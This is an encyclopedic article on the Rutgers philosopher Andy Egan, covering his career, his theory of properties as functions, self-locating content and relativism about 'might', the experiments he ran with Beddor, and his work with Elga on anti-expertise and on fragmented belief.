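# Andy Egan: philosopher of language, mind and decision at Rutgers

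## Education, posts and collaborators

Andy Egan (born 1970) is an American philosopher and a professor at Rutgers University in New Brunswick, New Jersey. He works mainly on language and mind. Much of his writing concerns what people do when they say that something "might" be so or that a joke is funny, and how real people, as opposed to idealised ones, store and use their beliefs. Readers outside those fields mostly know him for his 2007 paper "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory". Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act you expect to cause the best results, given your present beliefs about what causes what. Egan argued that following this rule is sometimes irrational. Decision theory has never been his main subject, though. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists language and mind as his specialisms and decision theory as the last of four further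 interests.

### Posts

Egan received a BA from the University of Wisconsin in 1993 and then an MA in philosophy from the University of Colorado in Boulder. He did his doctorate at MIT under Stephen Yablo. He submitted his dissertation, *Non-Standard Features*, on 18 December 2003, but the degree is dated February 2004, so some accounts give 2003 and others 2004.

After MIT, Egan worked at Western Washington University, the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and the University of Michigan, according to his Rutgers University staff profile, *Andy Egan*. He held a postdoctoral fellowship at ANU and joined Michigan as an assistant professor in the fall of 2005. The department's chair was James Joyce, a decision theorist who later published a reply to Egan's counterexamples. Another junior colleague, Anthony Gillies, won a National Science Foundation grant to study how speakers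 exchange information with sentences of the form "It might be that p", which Egan was also writing about. The faculty list in the University of Michigan's *Michigan Philosophy News* (2006) gives Egan's areas as metaphysics, epistemology and decision theory, but omits language, which featured prominently in his later work.

He spent the 2006-07 academic year on leave at the ANU, working with Martin Davies, Ian Gold and Daniel Stoljar on how people perceive, interpret and explain delusional beliefs. The Australian Research Council funded the project.

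Egan moved to Rutgers in September 2009. A list of job changes on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Summary of Faculty Changes in Ranked PhD Programs Since Fall 2006 PGR* (2008), already showed him leaving a tenure-track post at Michigan for a tenured one at Rutgers, but it included moves that would take effect only the following year. Late in 2008, Joyce wrote in the University of Michigan's *Michigan Philosophy News* (2008) that Egan would start "in September". Egan's draft *Projectivism Without Error* (2009), dated 24 September 2009, gives his affiliation as Rutgers. Gillies also left Michigan for Rutgers, as Joyce reported in *Michigan Philosophy News* (2009). Brian Weatherson, who had already written with Egan on "might", had moved to Rutgers from Cornell, so several people interested in that word ended up in the same department.

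In January 2010 Egan added a quarter-time post as Professorial Fellow at Arché, a philosophical research centre at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. According to Leiter Reports' *Egan and Cohen Take Up Part-Time Appointments at St. Andrews* (2009), the five-year appointment involved no formal teaching; fellows join the centre's research projects and help supervise graduate students. His Rutgers profile still lists him as spending part of each year there. He is also his department's undergraduate director at Rutgers.

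### The dissertation

Egan's dissertation consists of three papers about properties, the features that things have or lack, such as being green or bent. He later published all three in journals. The paper on secondary qualities, such as colours and tastes, became the starting point for his theory of self-location.

Another of the three deals with colour experience. Many philosophers like intentionalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. An old thought experiment challenges this view. Suppose that ripe tomatoes look to Ann the way grass looks to Ben, and vice versa, although both call tomatoes red and neither seems mistaken. If both experiences correctly represent the tomato as red, they represent the same thing, yet they differ. Sydney Shoemaker, an American philosopher of mind, tried to reconcile intentionalism with the possibility of such a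 case. He proposed that the two experiences also represent different properties tied to how the tomato appears, and that the tomato really has both. Egan (2004), in *Non-standard features*, argued that Shoemaker's proposal fails in its details but that a closely related one may well succeed.

The remaining paper is about what a property is. It relies on possible worlds, which Egan uses in nearly everything else he writes. A possible world is a way things could have been, complete in every detail. The actual world is one of these. In another, a coin that in fact landed heads this morning landed tails. Something is possible if it happens in at least one world, and necessary if it happens in all of them.

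David Lewis, who did much to make philosophers take possible worlds seriously, used them to explain what properties are. On his account, a property is the set of its instances across all worlds. Being green, for example, is the set of all green things, actual and merely possible.

Egan thought the account failed for second-order properties, which are properties of properties. His example was the property of being somebody's favourite property, but being somebody's favourite colour is easier to follow. In the actual world, green is somebody's favourite colour, so if being somebody's favourite colour is a set, green is a member of it. In some other world nobody likes green best, so green is not a member of it. But there is only one set, drawn from all the worlds at once, and green cannot be both in it and out of it.

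Lewis dealt with the parallel problem for people by using counterparts. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Egan and Lewis on Properties* (August 2005) illustrates this with Graham Greene, who was a writer but might not have been. For Lewis, Greene lives in only one world and is a writer there, but another world contains a counterpart of him, a person enough like him, who is not a writer. Greene therefore doesn't have to be both inside and outside the set of writers. This solution doesn't work for the colour green, because Lewis did not think that properties have counterparts.

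Egan fixed this by treating a property as a function that takes a world as input and returns the set of things that have the property in that world. If F is the property of being somebody's favourite colour, @ is the actual world and w is the world where green is nobody's favourite, then F(@) includes green and F(w) does not, so there is no contradiction.

Time raises the same difficulty. Green may be somebody's favourite colour this year and nobody's next year. The final version of the theory therefore takes a pair of a world and a time as its input, so F(@, this year) can contain green while F(@, next year) does not. In the published version, *Second-Order Predication and the Metaphysics of Properties* (2004), Egan held that contingency forces philosophers to give up sets of instances, whereas change over time only gives them a good reason to add times.

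Egan thought the benefits of using functions justified the added complexity. A set-based theory arguably commits its holder to the view that objects have temporal parts, so that, strictly speaking, a Tuesday-night slice of Greene is what is asleep. With functions, Greene himself can be asleep at one time and awake at another, and the theory of properties need not settle whether he has temporal parts. Egan also listed as advantages a smoother account of how predicates work, a way to avoid a problem in Lewis's theory of events, and a better treatment of beliefs about what time it is now.

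Schwarz replied that nothing needed repair. Lewis had two ways of handling a feature that a thing has in one case and lacks in another. He used counterparts for a limited class of intrinsic properties, such as being bent. In other cases he said that the supposed property is really a relation. The number 6 is a divisor relative to 18 but not to 17, and nobody explains this by finding a counterpart of 6 at 17. In Lewis's own example, from when Pluto still counted as a planet, the number nine numbers the planets relative to our world but not to others. Being somebody's favourite colour looks like a case of this second kind, at least if "somebody" means somebody in the world under discussion. Green bears this relation to some worlds and not to others.

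For Lewis, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, in this case pairs of a thing and a world. Such a set determines one of Egan's functions, which maps each world to the set of things paired with it. The original pairs can be recovered from the function by pairing each thing it returns for a world with that world. The set and the function therefore carry the same information, so according to Schwarz, Lewis already had Egan's functions but declined to call them properties.

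Peter Alward of the University of Lethbridge came to much the same view in his *Commentary* on the paper. Lewis admits that Egan's functions exist, and Egan ought to admit that Lewis's sets exist, so they disagree about which deserves the name "property" and which is more useful. Alward granted that ordinary usage favors Egan, since people do speak of things as having properties contingently, and he admitted that turning these second-order properties into relations has an "air of artificiality". The case on usefulness is also mixed. Egan thought that the first job of a property is to supply the meaning of a predicate, such as "is green". Schwarz agreed in his follow-up post, *First bunch of question*, that functions do this better than sets, but pointed out that Lewis would have found Egan's functions too simple for the job, because he also wanted inputs for places and for standards of precision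 (as in "strictly speaking").

Schwarz seems to be right about the mathematics, which greatly weakens the charge of contradiction. Egan can still claim that his theory fits the grammar better, since it treats "is somebody's favourite colour" as the predicate of one thing that it looks like, while Lewis has to say that the grammar is misleading. That is more a preference between two tidy systems than a refutation. The tool has remained useful beyond this dispute, however. A function that takes a time as well as a world can give different results at different positions within a single world, and Egan later added people to the input too.

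### Research topics and joint work

By 2006, according to that year's University of Michigan newsletter, Egan was working on three main topics: what role self-locating content plays in thought and speech, what makes beliefs and actions rational, and what pretense and imagination are. Self-locating content specifies who, where or when the thinker is, as well as what the world is like.

Work on rational belief and action needs a measure of how strongly someone believes something. This measure is called a credence, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it rained in Seattle yesterday thinks rain much more likely than not, and someone with a credence of 1 is certain of it. Credences can be pictured as a total weight of 1 that the believer divides among the possible worlds that might, for all they know, be the actual one. The credence in rain is the weight on the worlds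 where it rained. The remaining 0.3 is on the worlds where it didn't, so the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Theories of rational choice use credences to weigh outcomes. A bet that pays $10 if it rained is worth 0.7 × $10, or $7, to someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain, so they should be glad to buy it for $6.

Egan has also written about pretense and imagination. In "Pretense for the Complete Idiom" (2008), he used pretense to explain why "kick the bucket" does not mean what its words and grammar suggest. He and Tyler Doggett argued that there is a state that stands to desire as imagining stands to belief, so a person can in some sense want something without actually desiring it. They also wrote together about the ethics of food.

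Egan has written with co-authors throughout his career. The earliest work mostly on knowledge and on "might" as an epistemic modal, a word used to say what is possible given some body of information. The Philosophie.ch bibliography *Andy Egan* dates his paper with Adam Elga of Princeton to 2005. Egan's ties to some later co-authors date from his Michigan and Canberra years. Davies led him into work on delusion, and Tim Sundell was a doctoral student at Michigan while Egan taught there.

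| Collaborator | Subject | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Weatherson | The value of diversity; epistemic modals | "Prankster's Ethics" (2004); "Epistemic Modals in Context" (2005); *Epistemic Modality*, an edited book (2011) |
| John Hawthorne | Epistemic modals | "Epistemic Modals in Context", with Weatherson (2005) |
| Adam Elga | Believing that one's own beliefs are wrong | "I Can't Believe I'm Stupid" (2005) |
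| Tyler Doggett | Imagination, desire and feelings about fiction | "Wanting Things You Don't Want" (2007); "How We Feel about Terrible, Non-Existent Mafiosi" (2012) |
| Martin Davies | Delusion | "Delusion: Cognitive Approaches" (2013) |
| Bob Beddor | Epistemic modals and experiments on speakers' judgements | "Might Do Better" (2018) |
| Dirk Kindermann | Relativism and self-location; theories of content | "De Se Relativism" (2019); *Unstructured Content* (2025) |
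| Michael Titelbaum | Self-locating belief | "Self-Locating Beliefs", *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2022) |
| Tim Sundell | The notion of update | "All Update is Goat Update" (draft) |

Egan edited *Unstructured Content*, a collection of new essays from Oxford University Press, with Peter van Elswyk, Dirk Kindermann and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. On an unstructured theory, the content of a sentence or belief is just the set of possibilities in which it is true, with no parts corresponding to the words. Egan has worked in this framework since his dissertation. Its best-known weakness is that it seems to fail to distinguish contents that differ. For example, "Two and two make four" and the hardest theorem in mathematics are both true in every possible world. If content is only a set of worlds, the two have the same content, and a child who believes the first already believes the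 second. Several of the essays address this controversy, and others apply unstructured theories to questions about rationality and about what speakers commit themselves to.

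## Self-locating belief and relativism: evidence from language

Someone can know everything about what the world is like and still not know where they are in it. "Self-Locating Beliefs" (2022), Egan and Michael Titelbaum's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, illustrates this with an example from John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he doesn't know who or where he is until he can think "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this is aisle five". In much of his work on language, Egan asks whether ordinary sentences can convey this kind of information.

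### The map and the arrow

Egan explained self-locating belief with zoo maps in a 2006 essay for the University of Michigan's philosophy newsletter. A map without a "you are here" arrow shows where the lions, the concession stand and the exit are. If two copies of it differ, at least one is wrong. But if the maps have arrows, the copy by the monkey house should differ from the one by the viper pit. A visitor can use a map with an arrow to rule out places where they might be standing, as well as ways the zoo might be laid out.

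The map without an arrow has possible-worlds content, which Egan models as a set of possible worlds. Adding the arrow gives the map self-locating content, which he models as a set of positions within worlds. A position is a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩ of a world, a time and an individual. To believe that your pants are on fire is to believe that your position is one of the triples for which i's pants are on fire at t in w.

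Egan took this framework from David Lewis, who set it out in 1979. Lewis noticed that self-locating content can represent both what the world is like and where someone is within it. Any set of worlds can be rewritten as a set of positions that includes, for each world, either every position in it or none. Egan calls contents of this sort "boring" and those that distinguish between positions in the same world "interesting".

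### Secondary qualities

Philosophers since Democritus have been tempted to say that secondary qualities, such as colours, tastes and smells, are less real than primary qualities, such as shapes. In his essay, a less technical version of his paper "Secondary Qualities and Self-Location", Egan asks what would have to be true for this way of talking to make sense. He sets three requirements. A secondary quality must depend in some way on observers. A thing must be able to have it relative to one observer and lack it relative to another. And it must be less than fully real, even though people are right to say that things have it.

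The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Egan accepts Gideon Rosen's argument that treating a taste as just a tendency to cause certain sensations in people doesn't meet it. Loud drumming tends to annoy fox terriers and Vegemite tends to please Australians, and these facts are as objective as any other. People may have parochial reasons for caring about such facts, but that doesn't make the facts less objective.

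Egan's solution is to look at the content of the judgment instead. Suppose that Vegemite tastes great to all Australians and awful to all North Americans. Well-informed people on both continents must then agree that Vegemite tastes great to Australians, since anyone who doesn't has missed a fact about the world, but they need not agree that Vegemite tastes great. Egan proposes that this last claim is self-locating, so it is correct for the Australians and incorrect for the North Americans. Similarly, if Egan is in Canberra and you are in Ann Arbor, you should agree that Sydney is near Egan, but you should not agree about whether Sydney is nearby.

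This meets the requirement of less than full reality, because tasting great is absent from the description of the world that every fully informed person must accept. It also allows for relativity, since Vegemite can taste great for one person and not for another. It provides a kind of observer-dependence too, because nothing is tasty or nearby in a world considered from no position. Those features appear only when one adds the arrow. Egan admits that his account does not establish a stronger kind of dependence, on which nothing would have been coloured without observers, because an object in a world without people could still be the kind of thing that would look green to him.

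The proposal doesn't reproduce the traditional list of secondary qualities. Being nearby counts as one, unless we also require that secondary qualities concern how things appear to the senses. Egan even suspected that colours are not secondary qualities, but he had shown that the traditional talk of secondary qualities could be coherent. Whether a word has self-locating content depends on how people use it. The word he and his co-authors examined most closely was "might".

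### Whose information does "might" concern?

Whether the sentence "She might be in Prague" is true depends on what someone knows. According to contextualism, the speaker's context determines whose knowledge matters. On a simple version of the view, the sentence is true if nobody in the relevant group, usually the speaker and those around them, knows that she is not in Prague.

Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson (2005) tested this rule on an example in *Epistemic Modals in Context*. Myles, a CNN reporter in Cleveland, says that Professor Granger "might be in Prague". She had planned to go there, and nobody in Cleveland knows that she changed her mind. Granger hears him from a beach in the South Pacific. Under the simple rule, what Myles said is true. But if he was right, then she might be in Prague, and she knows that she is not, so she is sure that he got something wrong.

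A contextualist could reply that Granger's knowledge counts too, perhaps because everybody's does. Then Myles spoke falsely, as Granger thinks. But Myles knows that Granger knows where she is, so on this view he should realise that "she might be in Prague" and "she might not be" cannot both be true. He can sensibly say both, though, because people use "might" when they don't know something themselves, even if they know that somebody else does.

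Another option is to require that the speaker's own knowledge always counts, and there is good evidence for this. Suppose Jack forgets he has ten fingers whenever he eats pepperoni pizza. Jill, who knows that he has ten, cannot truly say "He might have eight fingers", even though Jack is the obvious person to be talking about. But the requirement gives the wrong result for reports of what other people think. Granger can correctly say "Myles thinks that I might be in Prague". If "might" has to include her own knowledge, she is claiming that Myles thinks that, for all Granger knows, Granger is in Prague, which would be an absurd thing to think and is not what Myles thinks.

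We could make an exception for reports. But then it could be true that Myles believes that Granger might be in Prague, and true that his belief is correct, but false that Granger might be in Prague. That is hard to accept, and we would need other exceptions too. A military instructor at West Point could tell his troops to burn away the foliage if there might be snipers in the trees. He means that they should burn it if they don't know whether there are snipers, regardless of what he knows.

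The remaining option is to let "might" work without a fixed rule, like "nearby", which can concern whatever place is relevant. This leaves Jill's case unexplained, since Jack's knowledge is clearly relevant there. The two words also behave differently in reports. Suppose Ophelia, on the phone from San Francisco, says there are lots of wineries nearby. If someone then asks Guildenstern about wine-growing in Florida, he can't answer "Ophelia thinks that there are lots of wineries nearby". But people reporting a "might" claim repeat the speaker's word without hesitation, whatever they know themselves.

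Egan and colleagues concluded that we should replace contextualism with relativism, on which one utterance can be true as assessed by one person and false as assessed by another. What Myles said is true for Myles and false for Granger. This makes reports easy to explain, because Granger attributes to Myles exactly the content Myles expressed. They rejected a different kind of relativism, on which the content itself changes with the listener. If Keith's mother tells him to carry an umbrella on just those days when it might rain, and he takes one on a day with a 50% forecast that turns out dry, he has done what she told him. He doesn't become disobedient the next day, when he knows it stayed dry, as he would if the content of her instruction changed with what he knew.

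John MacFarlane, a philosopher at Berkeley, was working on a similar theory. MacFarlane (2003) pointed out that when people say something "might" be so and then learn that it isn't, they tend to withdraw the claim and regard it as false. He later noted that he and Egan's group had reached overlapping conclusions independently, although a different 2003 paper of his, on statements about an open future, had helped to inspire theirs. He also showed them an early version of his work on "might" while they were writing. Both MacFarlane and Egan's group relied mainly on their own sense of what competent speakers would say.

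### How to assert something self-locating

In *Epistemic modals, relativism and assertion* (2006), Egan made the theory more precise. "It might be that P" is true at a position ⟨w, t, i⟩ if P is compatible with everything within i's epistemic reach at t in w. Epistemic reach covers what i knows and, in some contexts, what i could easily find out.

In his main example, James Bond has planted a bug in the Alpine base of SPECTRE, a criminal organisation, along with false evidence that he is in Zurich. Back in London with his colleague Felix Leiter, he overhears the villain Number 2 tell his boss, Blofeld, "Bond might be in Zurich". Blofeld can appropriately reply "that's true", but Egan thought that Felix, who can see Bond in front of him, could not. He was less confident that Felix should say "that's false", because this sounds like accusing Number 2 of a mistake when he has reasoned perfectly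 well. Egan also thought the relativist judgment was stronger for "probably" than for "might". Both points matter for the later experiments.

Egan then raised a problem for his own position. On a model of assertion that he took from Robert Stalnaker, a successful assertion leads the listener to believe the same content as the speaker. Suppose that Bond sets Blofeld's pants on fire with an incendiary dart, and Blofeld shouts "My pants are on fire!" If that sentence had self-locating content, Number 2 would come to believe that his own pants were on fire and would turn the fire extinguisher on himself. Since people don't react like this, "my pants are on fire" must express an ordinary claim about Blofeld. But if passing on self-locating beliefs always misleads people in this way, no sentence should have self-locating content, which threatens relativism about "might".

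Egan's answer begins with a rule he calls the Exclusion Constraint, under which cooperative speakers should not assert anything that, if accepted, would give someone in the conversation a false belief about their own position. Blofeld would break this rule if his sentence were self-locating, because Number 2's pants are fine. "Bond might be in Zurich" can be self-locating without breaking it, because people in a cooperative conversation can easily tell each other what they know, so what is within one person's reach is usually within everyone's. If Bond might be in Zurich as far as Number 2 can tell, the same holds for Blofeld, and each can accept the belief from the other without being misled. Felix would be misled if he accepted it, but the rule doesn't cover him because he is eavesdropping.

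The answer also seems to fit a case from the 2005 paper. Tom is lost in a maze and asks Sally whether the exit is to the left. Sally knows but doesn't want to help, so she says "It might be. It might not be." Egan and his coauthors found her reply slightly awkward, as one would expect if "might" works best between people willing to share what they know.

Disputes about taste and comedy raise similar issues. In the 2005 paper, a vulture called Vinny says that rotting flesh tastes great. A human can report that Vinny thinks so but would not add "and he's right", although Vinny doesn't seem to have made a mistake. In *Projectivism Without Error*, Egan gives other examples of people who disagree without either side clearly being wrong, such as people who pick out different colour chips as pure blue with no tinge of green. He has also written "Disputing about Taste" and "There's Something Funny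 about Comedy", which his publication list subtitles "A Case Study in Faultless Disagreement". The Exclusion Constraint may help explain why people argue about whether a joke is funny, even though it can be funny for one person and not for another. It makes sense to tell someone that a joke is funny if you both assume that you have roughly the same sense of humour, since it should then be funny for both of you or for neither. If it becomes clear that your senses of humour differ, there is little left to argue about, because neither of you needs to dispute what the other finds funny.

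### Experiments on ordinary speakers

Other philosophers didn't always share Egan's judgment about Felix, so some began to ask the public. *Might do better* (Beddor and Egan 2018) reviews the two main sets of experiments up to that point, both of which seemed to favour contextualism.

Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin (2014) told online participants about Fat Tony, a mobster who fakes his own death. A forensic expert studies the planted evidence and says "Fat Tony might be dead". Participants knew that Tony was alive, so a relativist would expect them to call the expert's statement false. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), their average rating was about 5 for the claim that what the expert said was true and about 2 for the claim that it was false. In a second version, Tony watches the expert on television and comments on the statement. Participants gave ratings of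 about 5 when he called it true and about 3 when he called it false.

People were much more willing to have speakers take such statements back. In another of Knobe and Yalcin's stories, someone says that Joe might be in Boston and then learns that he is in Berkeley. Participants gave an average rating above 5 to the claim that it would be appropriate for her to take back what she said, but only about 3 to the claim that it was false. Justin Khoo (2015) found a similar gap with the Fat Tony story. Participants gave 5 to the claim that it would be appropriate to reject the expert's statement by saying something like "No, Fat Tony is alive", but 2.4 to the claim that the statement was false. These results are close to the hesitation Egan had reported about Felix. They are also awkward for simple contextualists, who have to explain why anyone should take back or reject a statement that was true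 and still is.

Beddor and Egan responded by making relativism more flexible. On their view, "Tony might be dead" still has self-locating content, but someone assessing it can ask whether it is true for themselves or true for the speaker. The choice depends partly on the question under discussion, which is the question the people in the conversation are trying to settle. Suppose Alex says "The keys might be in the car" and Billy replies "No, I had them when we came in the house". If they just want to find the keys, Alex can say "OK, I was wrong". If Billy adds "Why did you say that?", the conversation turns to whether Alex had good reason to speak, and Alex can answer "I only said they might be there". When the question is unclear, people may charitably choose the standpoint that makes the speaker right, which would explain the earlier results. Rejecting or retracting a claim, by contrast,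 always depends on one's own current information.

Beddor and Egan tested this with two versions of each story. In one, a character asks whether a statement is true to learn the underlying fact, such as whether Tony is dead. In the other, the character wants to know whether the original speaker did their job competently. Participants then chose whether the correct answer was that the statement was true or not true.

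| Statement | Participants analysed | "Not true" when the fact is at issue | "Not true" when competence is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accuphine [a new drug] might cure you" | 104 | 85% | 67% |
| "Fat Tony might be dead" | 120 | 59% | 33% |
| "Fat Tony is probably dead" | 224 | 69% | 53% |
| "You probably don't have strep throat" | 221 | 74% | 39% |
| The same, with answers that mention "what she said" | 229 | 73% | 17% |

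All five differences were statistically significant. In a separate check with 117 people, most could tell what was at issue in the Fat Tony story. Of those who read the first version, 89% said the detective mainly wanted to know whether Tony was alive, compared with 20% of those who read the second.

The "probably" experiments were meant to rule out a contextualist explanation. When people reply "that's not true" to "Tony might be dead", they may only be denying that Tony is dead, and they may be more likely to do this when everyone wants to know whether he is. In the strep throat story, a first test shows a 75% chance that the patient is healthy, and a later one shows a 90% chance that he has strep. The second doctor therefore doesn't know for certain that he is ill, but most participants still said that the first doctor's "probably" statement was not true when the illness was at issue.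 The final experiment used the answers "No, what she said isn't true" and "Yes, what she said is true" to make sure people were judging the statement itself.

These results are useful, but the two versions of each story differ in more than the question under discussion. In the strep throat story, which produced the largest differences, only the competence version tells readers that the second doctor has checked the first doctor's work and found no mistakes. That could make people more willing to call her statement true, whatever the topic of conversation. The 90% chance of illness may also have led some participants to treat "you don't have strep" as simply false. In two of the stories, most people chose "not true" even when competence was at issue, which Beddor and Egan had not expected.

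### Replies and later work

Dowell (2011), in *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals*, argues that contextualism can also handle the difficult cases if it properly explains how a context shows whose information the speaker has in mind. Dowell also gives a good example in contextualism's favor, in which someone explains why they bought a lottery ticket by saying "I might win". After they lose, it would be odd for them to admit that what they said was false. Beddor and Egan reply that the conversation is then about whether buying the ticket was reasonable, so the buyer's earlier information is what matters.

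The linguist Craige Roberts uses the question under discussion to defend contextualism. When nobody is asking what the speaker knows, listeners respond to the possibility the speaker has raised rather than to the claim about the speaker's knowledge. Derek Ball suggests that what people later retract or reaffirm can affect what their earlier assertion meant. If so, a later retraction need not show that truth varies from one assessor to another.

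MacFarlane (2010) observed in *Epistemic Modals* that there was wide agreement that standard contextualism faced a serious problem, but not much about how to solve it. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, Egan's former colleague at Michigan, developed cloudy contextualism. They think a context often fails to settle whose information matters, so a speaker who says "might" puts forward several claims at once. Beddor and Egan admit that cloudy contextualism could probably explain their results if listeners respond to whichever claim bears most on the question under discussion. Their experiments are therefore better evidence against simple forms of contextualism and relativism than for relativism in particular.

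Expressivists hold instead that speakers use "might" mainly to express a state of mind in which a possibility remains open, rather than to describe anyone's information. Yalcin has argued that if they are right, people should be ambivalent about whether an overheard "might" claim is true. The experiments did find a good deal of ambivalence, although expressivists would still have to explain why the answers change with the topic of conversation.

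In a 2021 handout on different kinds of relativism, Egan asks what observations about an area of language would favor one kind over another. He returned to the withdrawal of earlier claims in "Assertion and Retraction" (2024), written for a collection on retraction. His publication list also includes a long-unfinished paper called "What I Probably Should Have Said about Epistemic Modals".

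## Rational belief: a proof and observed failures

While Egan was working out what people mean by "might", he also studied rational belief. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) proved mathematically that there are limits to how mistaken someone can reasonably think they are about a subject.

### Unreliable and anti-reliable

An unreliable source of belief doesn't track the truth very well, while an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong. Suppose you have no idea whether a mushroom is edible, and your only evidence is a friend's opinion. If she is right about 60% of mushrooms, edible or not, your credence in what she tells you should be 0.6. If she is right half the time, you should ignore her. But if she is right only 10% of the time, she is as useful as a friend who is right 90% of the time, because you can believe the opposite of what she says.

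You can treat your eyes and memory in much the same way. If you learn that your eyesight is unreliable, you should be less sure of what you seem to see and rely more on other evidence. It is harder to know what to do if you learn that your considered opinions are unreliable, since these are what you believe after making every correction you can think of.

Egan and Elga imagine a geologist, Professor X, who studies the track record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs about geology tend to be positively wrong. This conclusion is unproblematic until she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should then change her geological opinions so that she stops being an anti-expert, because her bad record is evidence that her present views are mistaken. She can reasonably think that she was an anti-expert until now, but not that she still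 is one. If she expects any new opinion of hers to be wrong too, switching to the opposite views won't help, and she should suspend judgment.

### The limit on self-doubt

The simplest version of the result concerns a single claim, M, such as "this rock is volcanic". Someone is an anti-expert about M if their credence in M is above 0.5 when M is false or below 0.5 when M is true.

Suppose the geologist's credence in M is 0.9 and she knows this. She then knows that she is an anti-expert about M only if M is false. If her credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, her credence that M is false is 0.1, so her credence that she is an anti-expert about M must also be 0.1. If her credence in M were 0.2, she would lean against M and be wrong only if it were true, so her credence that she is an anti-expert would be 0.2. In general, someone with credence x in M can give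 at most the smaller of x and 1 − x to being an anti-expert about it, which is never more than one half.

This argument has no premise about evidence. A long record of failure can make the geologist less sure that the rock is volcanic, but it can't leave her confidence at 0.9 and also convince her that she is probably wrong.

To extend the idea to a whole subject, we need a measure of how inaccurate a set of credences is. Egan and Elga used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's credence in each claim and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives every claim a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

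Suppose the geologist has a credence of 0.9 in each of ten claims. Each true claim adds 0.01 to her total and each false one adds 0.81. If we count anyone whose average per claim is above 0.5 as an anti-expert, she is one only if at least seven claims are false. But she expects just one to be false, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If q is her credence that at least seven are false, she must expect at least 7q false claims, so q can't be more than 1/7, or about 0.14. This holds even if she thinks the claims are likely to be true or false together.

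Egan and Elga assumed that a rational person is coherent, is certain what her own credences are, and is reasonably accurate about them. They concluded that counting yourself as an anti-expert must involve "either incoherence or poor access to one's own beliefs".

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, rejected the assumption that a rational person is certain of her own credences. People sometimes misjudge how strongly they believe things, and even a perfectly rational person would have no grounds for being absolutely certain that she never does. He imagines psychologists telling him that he, like many people brought up in his culture, probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He argues that he should take this seriously, but should also think that, even if he has that credence, the chance that he is the Messiah is below one in a million. It can therefore be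 rational to suspect that you have a credence you consider much too high.

Christensen still thought that Egan and Elga's central insight was right, and the simple case supports him. Suppose the geologist's credence in M is 0.9, but she is only 95% sure that she leans towards it. To be an anti-expert, she must either be wrong about M or lean a different way than she thinks. Her credence that she is one is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, only a little above the limit of 0.1 that would apply if she were certain which way she leaned.

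Christensen also argued that the limit has less to do with the self than it appears. Suppose that he and his wife both have a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny. He is 90% sure that her credence is 0.8, but he thinks she is an optimist and puts the chance of sun at only 0.6 if that is her credence. Coherence then requires his own credence to be between 0.54 and 0.64, so he can't keep it at 0.8. He has to respect her opinion because it is so close to his, whether or not he realises it. By the same reasoning, Professor X would already have had the same problem before she found out who Z was, if she had known both what Z thought about each rock and how often Z was wrong.

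A limit on what you can think of yourself doesn't guarantee that there is something satisfactory for you to think. In 1982 Earl Conee described a device that makes people believe that their brain is in a certain state if and only if it isn't. A neurologist who has seen it work many times puts it on. If she believes that her brain is in that state, she is wrong. If she suspends judgement, she can infer that her brain is in that state, but then she believes it and is wrong again. Conee thought that she could reasonably refuse to draw the inference. Roy Sorensen thought this set too low a standard for rationality, and that she should instead refuse to believe that the device works on her, however impressive the trials were.

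Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, gives a case in which Sorensen's way out isn't available. The case involves the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to the state you would be in if you believed the thought. The thought is false if you believe it and true if you only consider it. You can work this out by reflection, so there is no evidence to reject. Egan and Elga's proof still holds, but a rational person may not always have a comfortable position that satisfies its assumptions.

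### Real people and their mistakes

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objected that "agents like us" are sometimes more rational for counting ourselves as anti-experts. Suppose a woman comes out of an underground station convinced that the river is to her left, although she knows from experience that she is wrong nine times out of ten. A coherent person would change her mind and stop being an anti-expert. But she can't shake off her conviction, so the best she can do is tell herself that she is wrong and turn right, which leaves her beliefs incoherent but gets her to the river.

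This kind of case is consistent with the proof, which concerns only people who are coherent and know their own credences. But it means that we shouldn't advise everybody to stop thinking of themselves as anti-experts, because someone who can't meet the standard of coherence may make things worse by trying to satisfy one part of it.

It is also hard to say what the woman believes about the river. Elga (2005) discusses a more common example in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*. Most people overestimate how friendly they are or how well they drive, and don't correct for this after they learn about the bias. Elga suggests that they can ease the tension by switching between two states of belief, a reflective one that allows for the bias and an unreflective one that doesn't. Egan developed this idea of divided belief much further.

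### Fragmented belief

Philosophers often model a person's beliefs as one consistent body of information that guides everything the person does on purpose. Egan argued against this picture in "Seeing and Believing" (2008). In a later chapter, "Fragmented Models of Belief" (2021), he argues that people often have information that guides only some of their behaviour.

One of Egan's main examples comes from David Lewis, who once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan imagines how someone who held them might behave. Asked which way is north, Lewis points along the tracks when he is on the train and across the street when he is on Nassau Street. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he gets from one to the other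 by walking at right angles to them.

A single consistent set of beliefs can't explain all of this, and Egan thinks that allowing the set to be inconsistent doesn't help much. Lewis behaves sensibly, following one map on the train and another on Nassau Street, whereas we might expect someone who thought that Princeton had an impossible layout to wander around at random or take up exotic geometry. Egan therefore gives him both maps, each consistent. Both show the street and the tracks as parallel, so that belief always guides him, but each of his beliefs about north guides him in only one place.

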